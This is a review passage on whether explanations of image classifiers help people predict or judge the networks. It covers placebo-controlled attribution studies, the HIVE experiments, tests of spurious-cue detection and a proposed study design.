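Researchers rarely test whether people can reason with an explanation by giving it to them and seeing what they can do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample.

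Some studies with people don't test whether explanations help them predict a network's behaviour. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw photographs masked according to an explanation and named the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with the paper's own method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. The paper calls this "forward simulation", which usually means predicting what a model will do. But an explanation that outlined a dog would do well on this test even if the network had relied on the grass. Participants in Ross and Doshi-Velez's pilot study and Guide Labs' study of concept names didn't use explanations to predict a model's output either.

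### Placebo explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether attributions help people choose the better of two models. They recruited 796 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each of ten rounds, participants saw two bar charts, each showing which features mattered most to a model that predicted Airbnb prices. They were then asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

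Each participant saw only one kind of chart. Some charts showed SHAP scores, and others showed ridge or lasso regressions, which are simple linear models. A placebo group saw random numbers.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

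Random numbers contain no information about the models, so 60.2% is surprisingly high. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people looked at each model's error, which was shown on screen, despite instructions not to rely on it. Choosing the model with the lower error would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27. A fair test therefore compares each explanation with the placebo rather than with chance. With 27 features, SHAP was about 9 points better than the placebo and nearly 20 points better than chance.

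The ridge result is more worrying. The explanation of a ridge regression is the model itself, apart from any features the chart leaves out, so it should be about as faithful as an explanation can be. Yet with 27 features, people who saw it chose worse than people who saw random numbers. They may have understood the weights but not known which weights suited New York. The number of features on the chart, from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference.

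This experiment is only indirect evidence about neural networks that classify images, because participants did not have to predict a model's decision and saw no photographs. It does show that people can have an accurate description of a model and still judge the model badly.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, came closer to the question by testing post-hoc and built-in explanations of image classifiers on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. The post-hoc method was Grad-CAM, which they applied to a standard network. The other three explanations came from networks with interpretable designs:

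- *BagNet* makes a heat map of the evidence for each class from small regions of the photograph, adds up each map, and predicts the class with the highest total.
- *ProtoPNet* compares regions of the photograph with *prototypes*, which are small patches of training images, and adds up weighted similarity scores.
- *ProtoTree* works through a decision tree, checking at each step whether a particular prototype is present.

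In the *agreement* task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also guessed which class the network had predicted. The main studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

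| Result for bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| People believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| People found the correct class, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| People found the correct class, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| People identified the network's prediction, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
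| People identified the network's prediction, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Guessing would give 25% in the last four rows. With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM's explanations of wrong predictions were almost as convincing as its explanations of correct ones.

When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps still identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but they found the correct class hardly more often than by guessing. The maps evidently gave them some idea of what the network had predicted but didn't help them see that the prediction was wrong. On ImageNet photographs, people identified the network's prediction less often, 48.0% of the time when it was right and 35.6% when it was wrong.

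BagNet's maps are faithful explanations, but they are hard to use. The network predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so people only had to find the most strongly coloured map to predict its output. They managed this about half the time when the network was right and barely more often than by guessing when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think that the maps for the leading classes look too similar. If two maps add up to 10.2 and 10.0, BagNet chooses the first, but nobody can add up colours by eye that precisely. Printing the totals beside the maps would let people pick the right one, but only by revealing the prediction.

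The prototype networks had a different problem, which was that people didn't see the similarities the networks were using. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores, and ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship with people's ratings either. People could still follow the logic of a decision tree, and answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. "This patch looks like that one" is a readable explanation, but it can mislead if the network measures similarity differently from how people judge it.

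*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE tests hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks work. The objection is fair, and these design choices may partly explain the low results. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found them overwhelming. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, but participants saw only the last two steps as choices. When an explanation is this long, researchers may have to choose between showing all of it and showing something people can follow.

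The study also casts doubt on measuring how well a heat map covers the object, a common substitute for testing people. For Grad-CAM, this measure had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task.

Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. After seeing their own results, they said how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they said 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. Some would presumably accept the loss of accuracy from robust training in return for clearer heat maps, even if the maps didn't help them.

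Kim and colleagues didn't vary how faithful the explanations were, so they didn't directly test whether people trust unfaithful ones. But if people believe most of a network's mistakes when they come with an explanation, an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible would probably convince them too. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people saw a few images with a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. Uninformative explanations shown with the first images made people's predictions worse, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

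### Cues that nobody mentions

People often want explanations to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can do this when the user doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers planted the misleading cues themselves. In one dataset, the network had to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image in the "pre-puberty" class and trained the network in the standard way. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

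To check whether a network had learned the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with it. They also trained comparison networks for which fewer than 10% of the images moved.

The heat maps came from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For the tag on hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For the blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.21.

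The difference probably arises because a heat map shows where in an image the network is responding, but not which property it is responding to. A tag is a distinct object in one place, so anyone who sees it highlighted can tell what it is. Blur is spread over the whole background, and even a map that highlighted the background perfectly wouldn't show whether the network was responding to the blur, the brightness or the objects there. This supports the narrower version of the claim, about maps over pixels.

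But changing the format of the explanation didn't solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user illustrates with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur, even when given blurred examples. Their third type of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It can reveal a cue only if the user already knows to test an image that contains it.

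The heat maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to networks that ignored the tag, the maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network was using it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. An effective explanation should lower the rating of a network that relies on such a cue. The table gives the median ratings.

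| Explanation | No warning, sound network | No warning, network relies on cue | Warning, sound network | Warning, network relies on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people to reject the flawed network unless they were warned, and that only TCAV did so when they were. The results are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed network one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanations rated the two the same. But the lower rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily still use a classifier its staff feel neutral about.

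*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this. But a person could miss a cue even if the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

None of these cues is hard to understand once someone has thought of it. "The network's output depends on whether the background is blurred", for example, is a clear description. But even if a non-robust feature has a simple description, a user may never find that description by looking at the explanation.

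All the networks in this study had standard training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the poor results, because Shah and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes gradients better at identifying useful pixels. The gradients of an adversarially trained network might therefore highlight a hospital tag more clearly, but the network could still rely on the tag, just as it could rely on the grass behind a dog.

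### Standard networks against the alternatives

The main practical question is whether people can predict a robust or inherently interpretable network better than a standard one. No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. In the older HIVE studies, people identified a standard network's predictions with Grad-CAM more often than they identified BagNet's. But the two networks had different architectures and different kinds of heat map, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of interpretable design.

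*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 705 people working with concept bottleneck models. In one experiment, people decided whether emails were fraudulent. The model based its answer on six concepts, such as whether an email mentioned a deadline or asked for a reply. One group worked alone, a second saw only the model's answer, a third also saw the concepts, and a fourth could change the concepts and watch the answer change.

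People working alone were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw only the model's answer and 83% for each of the two groups who saw the concepts. The differences between the three groups with help from the model were not significant. The concepts mattered more on emails the model got wrong. On those emails, people who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

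A second experiment asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people try changing them. This is encouraging, but it shows the benefit of displaying a model's concepts, not of building a model around them, because the people who saw only an answer were using the same concept bottleneck model rather than a standard network. The experiments also measured whether people classified the emails and birds correctly, not whether they could predict the model.

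*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could predict single units by asking them which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. Artificial images, used as explanations, helped people more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with a standard one. With real photographs as the explanation, people were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between the nine networks were not significant. Performance fell sharply when the difference in activation between the two new photographs was smaller. Someone who can predict a single unit may still be unable to predict the network's label, which depends on many units together.

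A direct test would need two networks with the same architecture and training photographs, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. A concept bottleneck version could be a third. People would first study some of a network's predictions with real explanations, placebo explanations or no explanations. They would then predict the network's answers for new photographs without explanations.

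The networks' accuracy would also have to be similar. Someone who names the object in each photograph will correctly predict the output of a 95% accurate network 95% of the time, without understanding the network. The test should therefore include many photographs that the network gets wrong, and should mainly measure how much explanations improve people's predictions. If explanations raised people's success from 70% to 72% for the standard network and from 80% to 90% for the robust one, the robust network would be 10 points easier to predict without explanations, and its explanations would improve predictions by 8 points more.

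A test of Ilyas and colleagues' argument should include questions about altered photographs. People could predict how the network will respond when someone covers the dog's ear or adds a tiny perturbation, which they could inspect in a magnified copy. If the argument is right, explanations of the standard network might help people predict the effect of covering the ear but should help little with the perturbation.

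This study would need roughly 440 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points between the two improvements. This assumes that individual results vary as much as in several of the HIVE studies, where their standard deviation was about 30 points. Showing each person more photographs would reduce the number of people needed.

### Explanations that lead to no action

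An explanation that helps people predict a network is not always useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that an explanation usually has to be faithful to be useful, but that faithfulness is rarely enough, and that people often produce explanations and then discard them without acting differently. They give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. The map changes nothing if the radiologist had already found the lesion and it doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant can't act on the explanation that being ten years younger would have changed the decision, even if it is perfectly faithful.

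Moshkovitz and colleagues trace the problem to methods that don't specify what anyone could change in response. A developer might be able to alter the training data or the weights, while a doctor might want the system to follow a medical rule but have no authority to retrain it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state who an explanation is for, what that person can change, and how the change will reach the system. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, for example, a person who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer.

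By this standard, two explanations of non-robust features could differ greatly in value. A hospital that learned its classifier was detecting faint stripes from one scanner could filter them out. If the explanation instead listed a hundred faint traces, the hospital might be able to do little except retrain or replace the classifier. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself, and their criticism isn't aimed at scientific research on networks. A faithful account of non-robust features could therefore be worthwhile even if no user could act on it.

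They also consider the objection that methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether a network's accuracy had improved. Explainability has no comparable measure, so new methods may just add to the confusion.

Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners shows that users' satisfaction is weak evidence of an explanation's quality. Explanations had helped 26 of them at least moderately, by their own account, although people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. But 15 didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 8 had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.
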